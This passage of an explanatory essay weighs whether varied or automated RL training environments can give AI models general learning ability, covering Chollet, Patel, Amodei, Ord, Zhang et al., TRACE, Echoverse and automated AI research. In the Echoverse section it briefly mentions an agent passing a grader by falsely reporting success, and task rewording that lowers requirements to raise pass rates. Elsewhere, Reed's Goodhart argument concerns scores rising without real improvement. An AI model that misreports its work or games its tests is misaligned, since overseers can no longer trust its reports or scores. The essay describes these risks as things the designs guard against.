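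DeepMind (2019) confirms that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, ranked above 99.8% of active players and started from agents trained on human games. The amount of practice is less certain. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* equates the 44 days of training with about 200 years of play. The two figures may count different things, since DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another and one figure may refer to a single agent. If the 200-year figure is right, the person's advantage shrinks to a factor of about nine.

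Years of play also differ from experience as Chollet measures it, which excludes repetition that teaches the learner nothing new and includes whatever the learner knew beforehand. A new StarCraft player already knows how to see, plan and read instructions, and understands what an army is. In the interview, Patel similarly suggested that people may be less efficient learners than they seem, since children drill arithmetic and algebra for years before they can do calculus. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs such building blocks, but said that people can also go beyond them. People probably learn StarCraft from much less practice than AlphaStar needed, but the comparison does not establish a factor of 2,500.

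The forum writer's second point, which holds whatever the exact ratio, is that AlphaStar didn't learn from its opponents after DeepMind stopped training it. The writer expects that a professional who played it a hundred times over a month would find its weaknesses and start to win. Some leading players suspected that this was why AlphaStar's results levelled off, because the top league is small and its members met the system repeatedly. That is only anecdote, but the public did much the same thing to OpenAI Five. When people say that somebody can play StarCraft, they usually assume that the person will adjust if an opponent tries something strange. A system that no longer learns can lack that part of the skill even if it has a higher rating.

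The writer also claimed that language models had not produced a single correct new idea in any field, despite being trained on millions of books. That has since proved wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. This result doesn't refute the argument about slow learning, because a system can need enormous amounts of practice and still discover something afterwards. But it removes the writer's main evidence, the supposed lack of new ideas, for arguing that models can do little beyond what their training data already contain.

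### If the work gets done

The main reply to this objection is that it may not matter how a system acquired its skills. In 2024 Patel, who later argued the sceptical side himself, asked Chollet to suppose that a company recorded the screens of all remote workers and trained a model on the recordings, and that the model then did all their jobs and produced trillions of dollars' worth of output. He asked whether Chollet would still call that memorisation.

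Chollet said that memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the work stays the same. He considers this valuable but distinguishes it from intelligence, which he says is needed "the moment you have to deal with change, novelty, and uncertainty."

Even on that answer, developers could in principle build general AI in the economic sense from trained skills if most work were stable. Chollet's objection would then be about what to call it. The practical disagreement is over how much work changes in ways that training has not covered.

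The speed of change matters because fixes take time. Suppose a fix takes eight weeks from the first observed failure to a model that customers can use. If a task changes once a year, the model does it the old way about 15% of the time. If the task changes every month, the model never catches up, while an employee may adapt the same day they hear about the change. Users can shorten the delay by explaining the change in the prompt, if they know about it and can describe it.

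Some changes are easy to prepare for. A government usually announces new tax rules before they take effect, so a developer can build the training tasks in advance. Changes made by an opponent are much harder to prepare for, because the opponent is looking for whatever the system handles badly. If a bank's model has a fixed way of detecting fraud, criminals can keep trying until something works, use it until the next fix arrives, and then look for another gap. In work like this, a system that learns slowly does the job worse, so even someone who cares only about output has to care about how quickly it learns.

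Most ordinary work lies between these cases, and here Patel and Chollet disagreed about the facts. Patel asked when a programmer's boss would notice that the programmer was a language model. Chollet said probably on the first day, because software development constantly involves new problems. He predicted that the number of software engineers would rise over the five years to 2029.

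## The view that enough varied training produces general ability

Both objections assume that a fix does little beyond removing the failure it targets. Some people who build and buy fixes think this is true only while training is narrow. They expect a model that practises a few kinds of task to learn just those tasks, but one that practises thousands to learn how to deal with tasks in general. In terms of the earlier inequality, they expect *k*, the number of other skills that an average fix brings with it, to start small and grow as training becomes more varied.

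### From tricks to procedures

An early version of this view appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. According to the essay, neural networks generalise as they are trained with more data and computing power and on harder problems. A toy example shows why variety might have this effect.

Suppose a model is trained to save files in an app with four unlabelled buttons, and the second one always saves. The rule "press the second button" gets a perfect score, so the training doesn't push the model to learn anything else. If the developer adds another app, in which the fourth button saves, the model can learn to tell the apps apart and keep one rule for each.

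A model that memorizes which button saves a file in each app needs 10,000 rules for 10,000 apps. But one procedure works in all of them: press a button, check whether the file was saved, and if it wasn't, undo the action and try the next button. With four buttons, this takes 2.5 presses on average. If the model also remembers which button worked, saving five files takes an average of 6.5 presses instead of 12.5. The model has learned to explore, recover from errors and learn within a session, although nobody built a separate task to teach any of these. In an app it has never seen, its stored rules would be right a quarter of the time, while the procedure always succeeds by the fourth press.

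Reinforcement learning could favour the general procedure over separate rules for each app. If the model practises 10,000 apps equally, only one attempt in 10,000 can strengthen the rule for a particular app, but every attempt can strengthen the procedure. The procedure also takes up less of the model's capacity than the rules would, though a model with billions of weights has room for many rules.

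In the same example, varied training can fail to produce general ability if the same 10,000 apps keep coming back and the grader rewards speed. Memorising then scores higher than the procedure, because a stored rule needs only one press. The procedure also works only because a wrong press can be undone in all these apps, so it would do damage in an app where one button permanently deletes the file. Variety therefore helps only to the extent that new tasks share something with the old ones, and only experiments on transfer can establish how much real tasks share.

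### The GPT-3 precedent

Supporters of this view point out that something similar happened in pretraining. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by pretraining a model on general text and fine-tuning it for each specific task. GPT-3 could do many such tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and it often beat the fine-tuned models. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared the RL of their day to language models before GPT-3. They predicted that developers would move from a small number of environments to thousands of varied ones, and that the resulting models would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells such environments.

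They base their estimate of how much practice this would take on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work. Giving RL as much computing power as pretraining would require about a thousand times what R1's RL stage used, and so about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They treat 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, similar to the human work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

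Barnett and colleagues expected much of this practice to come from "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. The model's program can then be checked against the original. The exercise is artificial, but it requires habits that are useful elsewhere, such as following long instructions exactly, noticing one's own earlier mistakes and not settling for work that only looks good enough. They acknowledged that good tests would take a lot of engineering. They also doubted that replication training would automate all work, because a model could become a sophisticated programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

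Three weeks earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had conceded that RL tends to produce models that do well on their training tasks and generalise poorly. They called this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and compared it to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little however much computing power the developer had. They thought the environments of 2025 were just as limited. For example, the standard tool for connecting models to the messaging program Slack could not search messages. They expected richer environments to produce models that learn from their own successes and failures in real use, without a custom environment or grader. If they are right, developers who made enough fixes would eventually not need to make any more.

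Dario Amodei defended a similar position when Patel asked him in February 2026 what the labs were now scaling. He said his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever methods matter much less than a few ingredients, among them computing power, plenty of varied data and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. He considers RL another such objective. As an example of generalisation from pretraining, he recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the list by doing a rough linear regression, although it had not been trained on that exact problem.

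Patel asked why a system that could learn like a person would need so much training. Amodei answered that a language model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped the human brain. He places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and human learning over a lifetime. If he is right, slow training is weak evidence of how fast the finished model can learn.

Patel also suspected that Amodei's emphasis on tasks with checkable results showed a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei replied that he already saw substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to those that are not. He was less certain about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, and said that in the bad scenario many abilities, but not all, would carry over to such work.

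The analogy with pretraining has two weaknesses. One is that scale increased along with variety. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so some of the improvement that Amodei attributes to broader data may have come from scale. The other is that RL gives a model practice only at what somebody can grade, whereas predicting text gives it practice at anything people write about. Erdil and colleagues recognise this problem. It is easy to check whether code passes a set of tests, but much harder to check whether it will be easy to maintain or whether an agent has understood a customer's vague request. Even a large number of environments may not teach a model to make such judgements if none of them requires it to.

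### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

A developer who wants to expand training on a spreadsheet program can have the model make more attempts at the same task (trajectory scaling), give it more tasks in that program (task scaling), or move it to programs that work differently (environment scaling). Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), who use these terms in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that only environment scaling teaches a model to cope with unfamiliar rules.

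In this view, an environment is a set of rules that determine which actions are available, what each action does, what the model can observe and what feedback it gets. A task only sets a goal under those rules. When the goal changes, the model can still use what it knows about how the environment responds. When the rules change, its old habits may stop working, and it has to learn by trial how the new environment responds.

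To count as different, two environments *E* and *E*′ must also differ from the agent's point of view. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between them as

*d*(*E*, *E*′) = the largest value, over all test strategies *π*, of *D*(records from *π* in *E*, records from *π* in *E*′)

A record is the sequence of observations, actions and feedback from one run, and *D* measures how much the likely records differ. If *d* is zero, none of the test strategies can distinguish the environments. Rewriting a program's internal code without changing its behaviour therefore adds nothing.

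This distinction helps in judging the training environments that labs buy. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI and chip industries, reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and test its ChatGPT Agent. Zhang and colleagues usually classify new goals on web pages as task scaling, because the agent still acts through the same clicks and keystrokes. The hundreds of sites may therefore have far fewer distinct sets of rules. Copies of programs that respond differently to the same actions would add more sets of rules.

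They propose giving models a fixed number of steps, *K*, to adapt to each of many environments, and training them to maximise their average score afterwards. If *K* is small and the rules differ enough between environments, a fast learner would score well, while a fixed strategy would score badly. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so a fix that served this goal would avoid his criticism that training can add skill without adding intelligence.

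The argument is theoretical, and Zhang and colleagues report no training experiment to support it. They prove that the best strategy for one environment is not, in general, the best across many, but they do not prove that training on many environments is enough to handle an unseen one. They also accept that more tasks may be all a developer needs if a product always works under the same rules, as many business tools do. They discuss the worry that models will learn the quirks of artificial environments, and suggest combining these environments with data from real platforms.

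### Paying for training once

Even if varied training generalises less than its supporters hope, they can still argue that developers can afford a lot of it. Epoch AI argues that a lab can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person, because the lab can copy the trained model. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a copy of a website for models to train on at about $20,000, and notes that labs reuse these copies for later models. Three hundred of them would cost $6 million, or six cents per user for a model with 100 million users.

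The amounts could grow a lot. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a large AI company could reasonably spend about $1 billion, a twentieth of its total spending, on training environments. That would buy a million at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. The post also suggests that an environment might be worth roughly as much as the computing power used to train on it, which it puts at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task.

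Brandon Wilson's "Schleppy AGI" (December 2025) grants that building skills this way is tedious but argues that it may be enough. Patel had used "schleppy", slang for tedious, to describe training pipelines that serve a single lab. The calculations above support Wilson's argument for skills that millions of users share. They don't support it for the biologist's slides, where a $20,000 environment would have one customer, unless training on shared skills also makes a model better at learning local ones.

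### Is RL too expensive to scale?

Ord argues that more RL gives poor returns for the computing power it uses. Patel relied on Ord's estimate in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel wrote that pretraining had improved along a clean public trend over many orders of magnitude, and that people were using its prestige to justify optimism about RL, which had no such trend.

Ord's November 2025 paper starts with two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think with 100 times as much computing power raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from RL was about half as large, Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement, or 10,000 times the compute to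 get from 20% to 80%. Similarly, in a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

To compare this with a GPT generation, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more thinking compute. A thousand is three factors of ten, and RL needs twice as many:

10^(2 × 3) = 1,000,000

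By this estimate, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord thinks labs had already increased it by about that much, but they had started from almost nothing. When RL is 1% of the pretraining budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, increasing RL tenfold makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL before it became too expensive.

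The result is very sensitive to the slopes. Taken literally, the scores in the first pair of charts make the RL line about 1.8 times less steep, not 2 times, which lowers the answer from a million to roughly 290,000. If a better method doubled the slope of the RL line, the answer would fall to 1,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites experiments, at much smaller scale, in which a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of total costs, and that better and more varied environments have probably made the slope steeper since.

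Amodei told Patel that performance also rises steadily with RL, both in contests and across a wide variety of tasks at Anthropic. He described the relationship as log-linear, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the training by the same factor. Ord assumes the same relationship, but they disagree about whether such increases in training are affordable. Amodei gave no number for the factor.

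Ord's training curves also come from one mathematics contest, so they measure the value of more RL compute for that kind of problem. Under the scaling view, new kinds of environment will improve performance on tasks outside the training set, and these curves cannot test that prediction.

Ord also finds that RL helps mostly by enabling models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one comparison. He worries that users then have to pay for this extra reasoning every time they use the model. Epoch AI agrees that the cost is real but estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5–10 each year, though benchmarks may overstate the ability of the cheaper models. The gains from longer reasoning partly support the scaling view, because checking a result and trying another approach are the kind of shared procedures that varied practice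 is supposed to teach.

### Will better environments speed up progress?

In a 2025 post, Redwood Research disagreed with people who expected a sudden jump in progress once labs replaced their poor training environments with good ones. It argued that labs had been improving their environments all along, and that this had already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Labs would need further improvements just to keep up the same pace. Moving more staff to environments would take them away from other work that was probably almost as useful. Redwood still expected better environments to be a big part of future progress, so it disputed the sudden "moment" that Barnett and colleagues forecast more than the value of the training.

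The trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that the time horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years, or grow about 4.4-fold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

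The forecast was therefore too slow, and Redwood Research had said so by the spring. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that several models in a row had beaten the author's expectations, which raised his opinion of how well RL works. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He thought public models could already complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, as long as the tasks are easy to check and need no new ideas.

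This does not settle whether better environments caused the speed-up. The author also credits software that organises a model's work on very large tasks, and he expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for pretraining. Ord had described pretraining as stalled, while Amodei said it was still producing gains. If the speed-up came largely from pretraining and longer runs, it is compatible with Ord's estimate for RL. Anyone who inferred from that estimate that overall AI progress would soon slow was wrong about 2026. The estimate now needs newer data, since its charts cover OpenAI models released between September 2024 and August 2025.

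According to the 2026 post, the models succeed at these huge tasks by writing a set of tests, running their program against it, fixing what fails and repeating, so a bad decision along the way seldom ruins the result. This general procedure is much like the one in the toy example and works across many kinds of software.

Varied training works less well where the model cannot easily check its own work. The author found that models often had poor taste and judgement, for instance about which research ideas to pursue, and that these were improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He suspects that judgement comes mainly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and he doesn't think it currently transfers well between fields. If he is right, labs would have to train it field by field or wait for better pretraining to improve it.

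## The view that AI systems will make the fixes themselves

If labs have to train judgement field by field, they need training material for every field. Some optimists accept this but reject the second premise of the whack-a-mole objection, that people have to design each fix. In the earlier inequality, *f* × (1 + *k*) > *s*, supporters of varied training hope for a large *k*, the number of extra skills that an average fix brings. Automation would instead raise *f*, the number of fixes per year. An engineer who needs a week for each task makes about 50 a year, so making a million tasks in a year would take 20,000 engineers. If software can make the tasks, their number depends mainly on computing power, and developers might keep up with new skills even if each fix teaches little beyond its target.

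### Where the tasks would come from

One route is to generate a whole environment from a written specification. Suppose a developer wants an agent to practise answering a company's email. An inbox can present endlessly many situations, but the software behind it may consist of a few small databases. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) takes advantage of this by having a language model write the task in plain language, a list of what the agent can do, and the criteria for judging the result. This is easier than writing a grader that inspects the databases, which requires working out how every possible action would change them.

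A model that writes a task in a single pass has trouble controlling the task's actual difficulty and making its grader reliable. *AutoGym* (2026) therefore starts from a blueprint with adjustable settings, which it changes as the model in training improves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, concludes that automatic methods can now build working environments, but individual environments do not give agents enough varied and reliable practice.

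Another route is self-play, in which one copy of a model, the setter, writes problems and another copy, the solver, attempts them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the setter for problems of useful difficulty. A simple reward for the setter would be *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's success rate. This reward is zero when the solver always or never succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time. As the solver improves, the setter has to find harder problems, so the practice need not run out. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites two 2025 papers on this idea, *Absolute Zero* and *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*.

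Self-play needs a judge that neither copy of the model can fool. The rules of chess provide one, and so does running a program and checking its output. A model has no comparable way to check whether a sales pitch would persuade a customer. If the copy that sets the tasks and the copy that solves them grade each other's pitches, each may learn only what the other rates highly.

Developers can also start from existing software. A working program already determines how the environment behaves, so no model has to invent the rules. In one simple method, a model inserts a bug into a project, confirms that one of the project's tests now fails, and makes fixing the bug the task. The original code shows that a solution exists, and the test checks each attempt. The replication training that Barnett and colleagues proposed also relies on existing programs. *Gym-Anything*, by Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck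 (2026), aims to turn any software into an environment for agents.

### Finding the weakness

A generator that does not know what a model gets wrong may produce many tasks the model can already do. Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, automated the search for weaknesses. Their system has a model attempt tasks in the setting where it needs to improve. An AI analyst then reads the records, lists the skills that the tasks require, and marks whether the model used each skill where it was necessary. For each skill, the system computes

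gap = share of failed attempts that lacked the skill − share of successful attempts that lacked it

and counts only the attempts that required the skill. Suppose an agent skips a check of the refund rules in 60% of its failures and 55% of its successes. The skipped check then explains little. If the figures are 60% and 10%, it is a good target for a fix. The system keeps a skill if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and at least 10% of all failures lacked it. One pass of this analysis takes about five minutes.

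Another AI agent writes an environment for each remaining skill. Each environment has the same tools as the original setting, an endless supply of new tasks and an automatic grader. The team uses RL in each environment to train a small add-on to the model, then trains a switching component that picks an add-on for each token the model produces.

On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service for an airline and a shop, four add-ons raised a small open model's pass rate from 32.9% to 48.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, three add-ons raised it from 26% to 41%. A stronger model gained 9.1 points on the first test and 5.2 on the second. The software result is more reliable because the diagnosis and training used tasks that were not in the test.

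Ten repeated analyses of the customer-service failures all found the same three weaknesses: handling structured data, finishing jobs with several steps, and checking that the conditions for an action are met before taking it. A few broad weaknesses accounted for most of the failures, which does not fit the idea of countless separate skills. But the benchmark has only 164 tasks in two kinds of business, and an employee meets far more situations than that in a year.

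To identify failed attempts, the system also relied on benchmarks that people had built. Unless someone has defined success, the analyst has no failures and successes to compare.

### One turn of Echoverse's loop

Much of the software people use at work is behind a login, which makes it a bad place for AI agents to practise. An agent learning to use a bank's website would move real money, nobody could reset the account between attempts, and the grader could check only what appeared on the screen. In *Echoverse* (July 2026), Pandya, Gupta and colleagues describe rebuilding such software at Microsoft Research. AI agents wrote ten working applications, including email, banking, health records and a lodging site, and two sets of web pages that each give practice with one kind of control.

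People first write "seeds", which are a few example scenarios, tasks and features. AI agents expand these into a specification and a list of checkable claims about the application. They generate the application with its database, then repair it until at least 95% of the claims hold. Other agents write tasks about the data in the database. They read the application's source code and operate its interface to make sure each task is possible.

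The loop then begins with an agent attempting a task, such as booking a particular listing for four guests on the lodging site EchoStay. The agent works in its own copy of the application's database. The grader compares the database before and after the attempt to check that it changed as the task required. A language model makes the final comparison so that a rounded answer of $288 passes when the exact figure is $287.62. It receives the outcome but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot pass by falsely reporting success.

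When an attempt fails, AI agents check whether the application, the task or the grader is at fault before they blame the model. In EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests prevented some correct bookings from registering. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. On one set of 37 forum tasks, frontend fixes and faster page loading raised the number solved from 0 to 36. A grader for the chat application no longer matched the data, and realigning it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%. The agents may reword a task, but they may not reduce what it requires in order to raise the pass rate.

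The smaller model trains only after the tasks have been repaired. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, attempts the repaired tasks, and the grader keeps the successful attempts as worked examples for the smaller model to imitate. The smaller model's remaining failures show what to repair or practise in the next round.

These repairs address a serious weakness of automatic generation. Quality checks take up most of a Mechanize engineer's week. Without them, a pipeline would produce faulty tasks faster than people could read them, and training on those tasks could teach a model to avoid features that work in real software.

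### What the training achieved

The smaller model, with 9 billion weights, was trained on 21,009 successful attempts from the twelve environments. Its average success rate over fourteen test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. It matched or beat GPT-5.4 on four of the sets. Twelve of the fourteen sets use applications or control types that appeared in its training, so the average mostly measures improvement in familiar software.

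On live websites, which the training data did not include, the gains were smaller. With a browser service that avoids blocks on automated visitors, the model's score rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on one benchmark and from 40.5% to 43.4% on another. Without that service, the scores rose by 4.7 and 7.7 points. Pandya and colleagues expected only modest gains, because those benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public sites, while their environments mostly involve changing records behind a login.

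The team also compared deep environments, where an early choice affects what the agent can do later, with shallow ones made of short, separate tasks. They built both kinds for two real websites, Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face, and tested the resulting models on the live sites. Training in shallow environments lowered the success rate on Allrecipes from 80% to 75% and left it at 48% on Hugging Face. Training in deep environments raised the rates to 85% and 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes was about two tasks and could be chance. The gain on Hugging Face, about six tasks, is somewhat better evidence. If the pattern holds, a pipeline could produce thousands of shallow environments and raise *f* without reducing the number of skills models lack.

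Practice on one kind of control carried over to types the model had never seen. One set of practice pages had date pickers, the calendars websites use for choosing a date, and the other had search filters. The team trained separate models on one or both sets and tested them on new types, such as a scroll wheel for dates. The table gives their success rates.

| Unseen control types | Before training | Trained on date pickers | Trained on filters | Trained on both |
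|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Search filters | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Practice on filters improved date picking almost as much as practice on date pickers did, so most of the gain cannot be specific to dates. The model may have learned general habits for operating unfamiliar controls, which would mean *k* is well above zero for this fix. It may also have become used to pages made by the same generator. However, the score of the model trained on both sets rose from 29.5% to 34.3% on a live-web benchmark, which suggests some of the gain is general.

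Repairing an environment seems to help too. After two rounds of the loop on EchoStay, a model trained on its tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. But the team tested each model in its own version of the site, and the repaired version allowed tasks that were impossible before. The rise therefore reflects both a better model and a better test, and the two effects can't be separated.

Adding environments helped more than adding examples from the same ones. As the number of examples grew from 6,400 to about 20,000, scores on one live-web benchmark barely moved, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and scores on the other fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding environments kept raising scores on the first benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' argument for varied environments lacked this kind of experiment, though twelve environments is far fewer than the thousands Barnett and colleagues had in mind.

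### What people and a stronger model supplied

Echoverse automates much of a task builder's work, but people still wrote the seeds and supervised the agents' building and repairs. The applications were also of familiar kinds. An AI agent can build a convincing bank website because it has read a lot about how they behave. It could not do the same for the biologist's slides unless somebody first recorded which dots were macrophages.

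The worked examples came from a stronger model, and the smaller model generally cannot get far beyond that model by imitating it. A lab that already has the best model has no stronger one to imitate, so a later round of reinforcement learning is more relevant to it. In that round, the smaller model learned from its own attempts in five of the applications, and its score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The gain did not require new demonstrations, though the model had first learned by imitation, and an OpenAI model helped with the grading.

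Automation also changes what counts as the learner in Chollet's form of the objection. If a system detects its own failures, creates the practice tasks it needs and trains on them without help, it makes sense to judge the whole system rather than only the model inside it. Chollet's measure would then count all the experience the system used to learn the new skill. Kang and colleagues' model made 5,120 practice attempts to gain 15 points in customer service, so this kind of learner would still look very inefficient compared with a new employee.

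### An automated researcher as the last fix

A more ambitious version of this view requires far fewer fixes. Developers would only have to make AI systems good at AI research, and those systems would work out how to build a model that learns as well as a person does. Nobody would then have to train models separately for law, biology or sales.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel compares the hope that AI systems will make the fixes themselves to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. People have tried to build general intelligence for most of a century. Patel doubts that AI systems without a child's basic ability to learn will succeed, even if a lab runs a million copies of them.

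Whether running more copies helps depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. A million copies won't help if the systems can never produce the necessary idea, but if one attempt in 100,000 produces it, a million independent attempts will almost certainly include it. The lab would still have to recognise the right idea among the others, and testing ideas about training takes a lot of computing power.

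A process can also produce a good learner without being one itself. Evolution produced children, though it cannot learn the way they do. Amodei's comparison of training with evolution suggests that a blind but very large search can be enough. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years, so its success is little evidence that a lab could carry out such a search. OpenAI's mathematical discovery in May 2026 also came from a system that learns slowly.

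By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), though that figure depends on what counts as leading.

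AI agents do some parts of this work better than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

An 11-week outside study of Anthropic by METR found evidence that this work speeds up progress. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found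 most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

These figures weaken Patel's inference that labs which train models to make slides do not expect to automate AI research soon. OpenAI was doing that kind of training while also working to automate AI research by a public deadline, and it reached the first stage on schedule.

Patel's doubt about the discovery itself is better supported. OpenAI writes that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Finding a new way to learn depends heavily on those choices, and Redwood Research found that models' research judgement was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. A system that runs experiments twice as fast may well help people find a better learning method. This is a weaker claim than saying the system would find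 one by itself, but it may be enough for this version of the view, which requires that the method be found, no matter who finds it.

### Can an isolated system tell whether it is improving?

Reed argues that even a successful automated researcher could not produce an intelligence that is good at everything. In his view, AI systems in a data centre, largely cut off from the economy, could not tell whether they were getting better at tasks they never encounter.

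He imagines a future Claude 8 trying to find out whether its new algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 can only measure that ability with a test. If the score rises, Claude 9 may be a better politician or just better at the test, and only voters could settle which. He calls the likely result a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

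More efficient learning would not solve this, in his view, because for many tasks there is nothing to learn from. The internet has plenty of advice on how to negotiate or raise money, but few records of people doing it step by step. Training on the advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Some information does not exist yet. Nobody knows what millions of customers will think of a new product until they can buy it, so even a perfect simulator would have no data to work from.

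Echoverse provides a small example of Reed's problem. As the number of training examples grew, the model's average score in the artificial applications kept rising while its scores on live websites levelled off or fell. Without the tests on live websites, a team would have concluded that the model was still improving in general. But training in a simulation can also improve performance on real websites. In an earlier experiment, adding the code-hosting application to the training raised the model's score on the real GitHub site from 58.5% to 63.4%.

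The evidence on automated research does not resolve this objection. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where even an isolated system could measure its progress. Outside such tasks, high benchmark scores can be misleading. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

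But the leading labs are not isolated, because customers already use their models, and the customers' complaints and corrections reveal failures that no internal test would find. Reed expects progress to come from this kind of deployment. His argument therefore counts against a sudden leap inside a closed data centre, but it is compatible with a slower process in which customers expose the failures and AI systems build the fixes. The speed of that process could depend on how quickly feedback arrives and whether customers agree to share their data.

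A lab might also test the ability to learn instead of testing every skill. It could give a new learning method practice in half of the fields it can simulate, then measure how quickly the method learns the other half. If the method learned every unfamiliar field from a few hours of experience, the lab would have good reason to expect the same in fields it cannot simulate. Reed doubts this too, because he thinks judging a learning method takes a varied set of real problems, such as evolution had. Every field in the lab's test would have a simulator that returns results quickly, which politics and business lack. A method that learns well from feedback within minutes could still do badly when the result of a decision arrives a year later and has a dozen possible causes.

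## What earlier piece-by-piece approaches to AI show

Long before language models, people hoped that a hand-built system would eventually take over its own improvement, and worried that the handwork would never end. Sceptics cite the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which Millidge likens to today's expert-written training data. Supporters of varied training cite language processing, where one general model replaced many specialised programs.

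### Getting knowledge out of experts

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem, mostly through if–then rules that people write. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. One of its rules used a few findings about a microbe, such as its shape, how it stained and where in the body it came from, to identify it as a member of a particular group of gut bacteria, with a certainty of 0.9.

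A knowledge engineer usually turned a specialist's knowledge into rules for a program. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from a 1984 book on MYCIN, describes the routine. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer makes the changes and reruns old cases to check that the program still gets them right. The specialist then tries new cases until the program gets one wrong, and they start again. They stop when the program handles a substantial number of new cases without problems.

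Getting knowledge from specialists into a program was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The engineer knew little about the field, and the words a specialist uses with a novice are too imprecise for a program. The rules were also less independent than the MYCIN team had assumed. Some specialists could not decide how certain a new rule should be without looking at similar ones.

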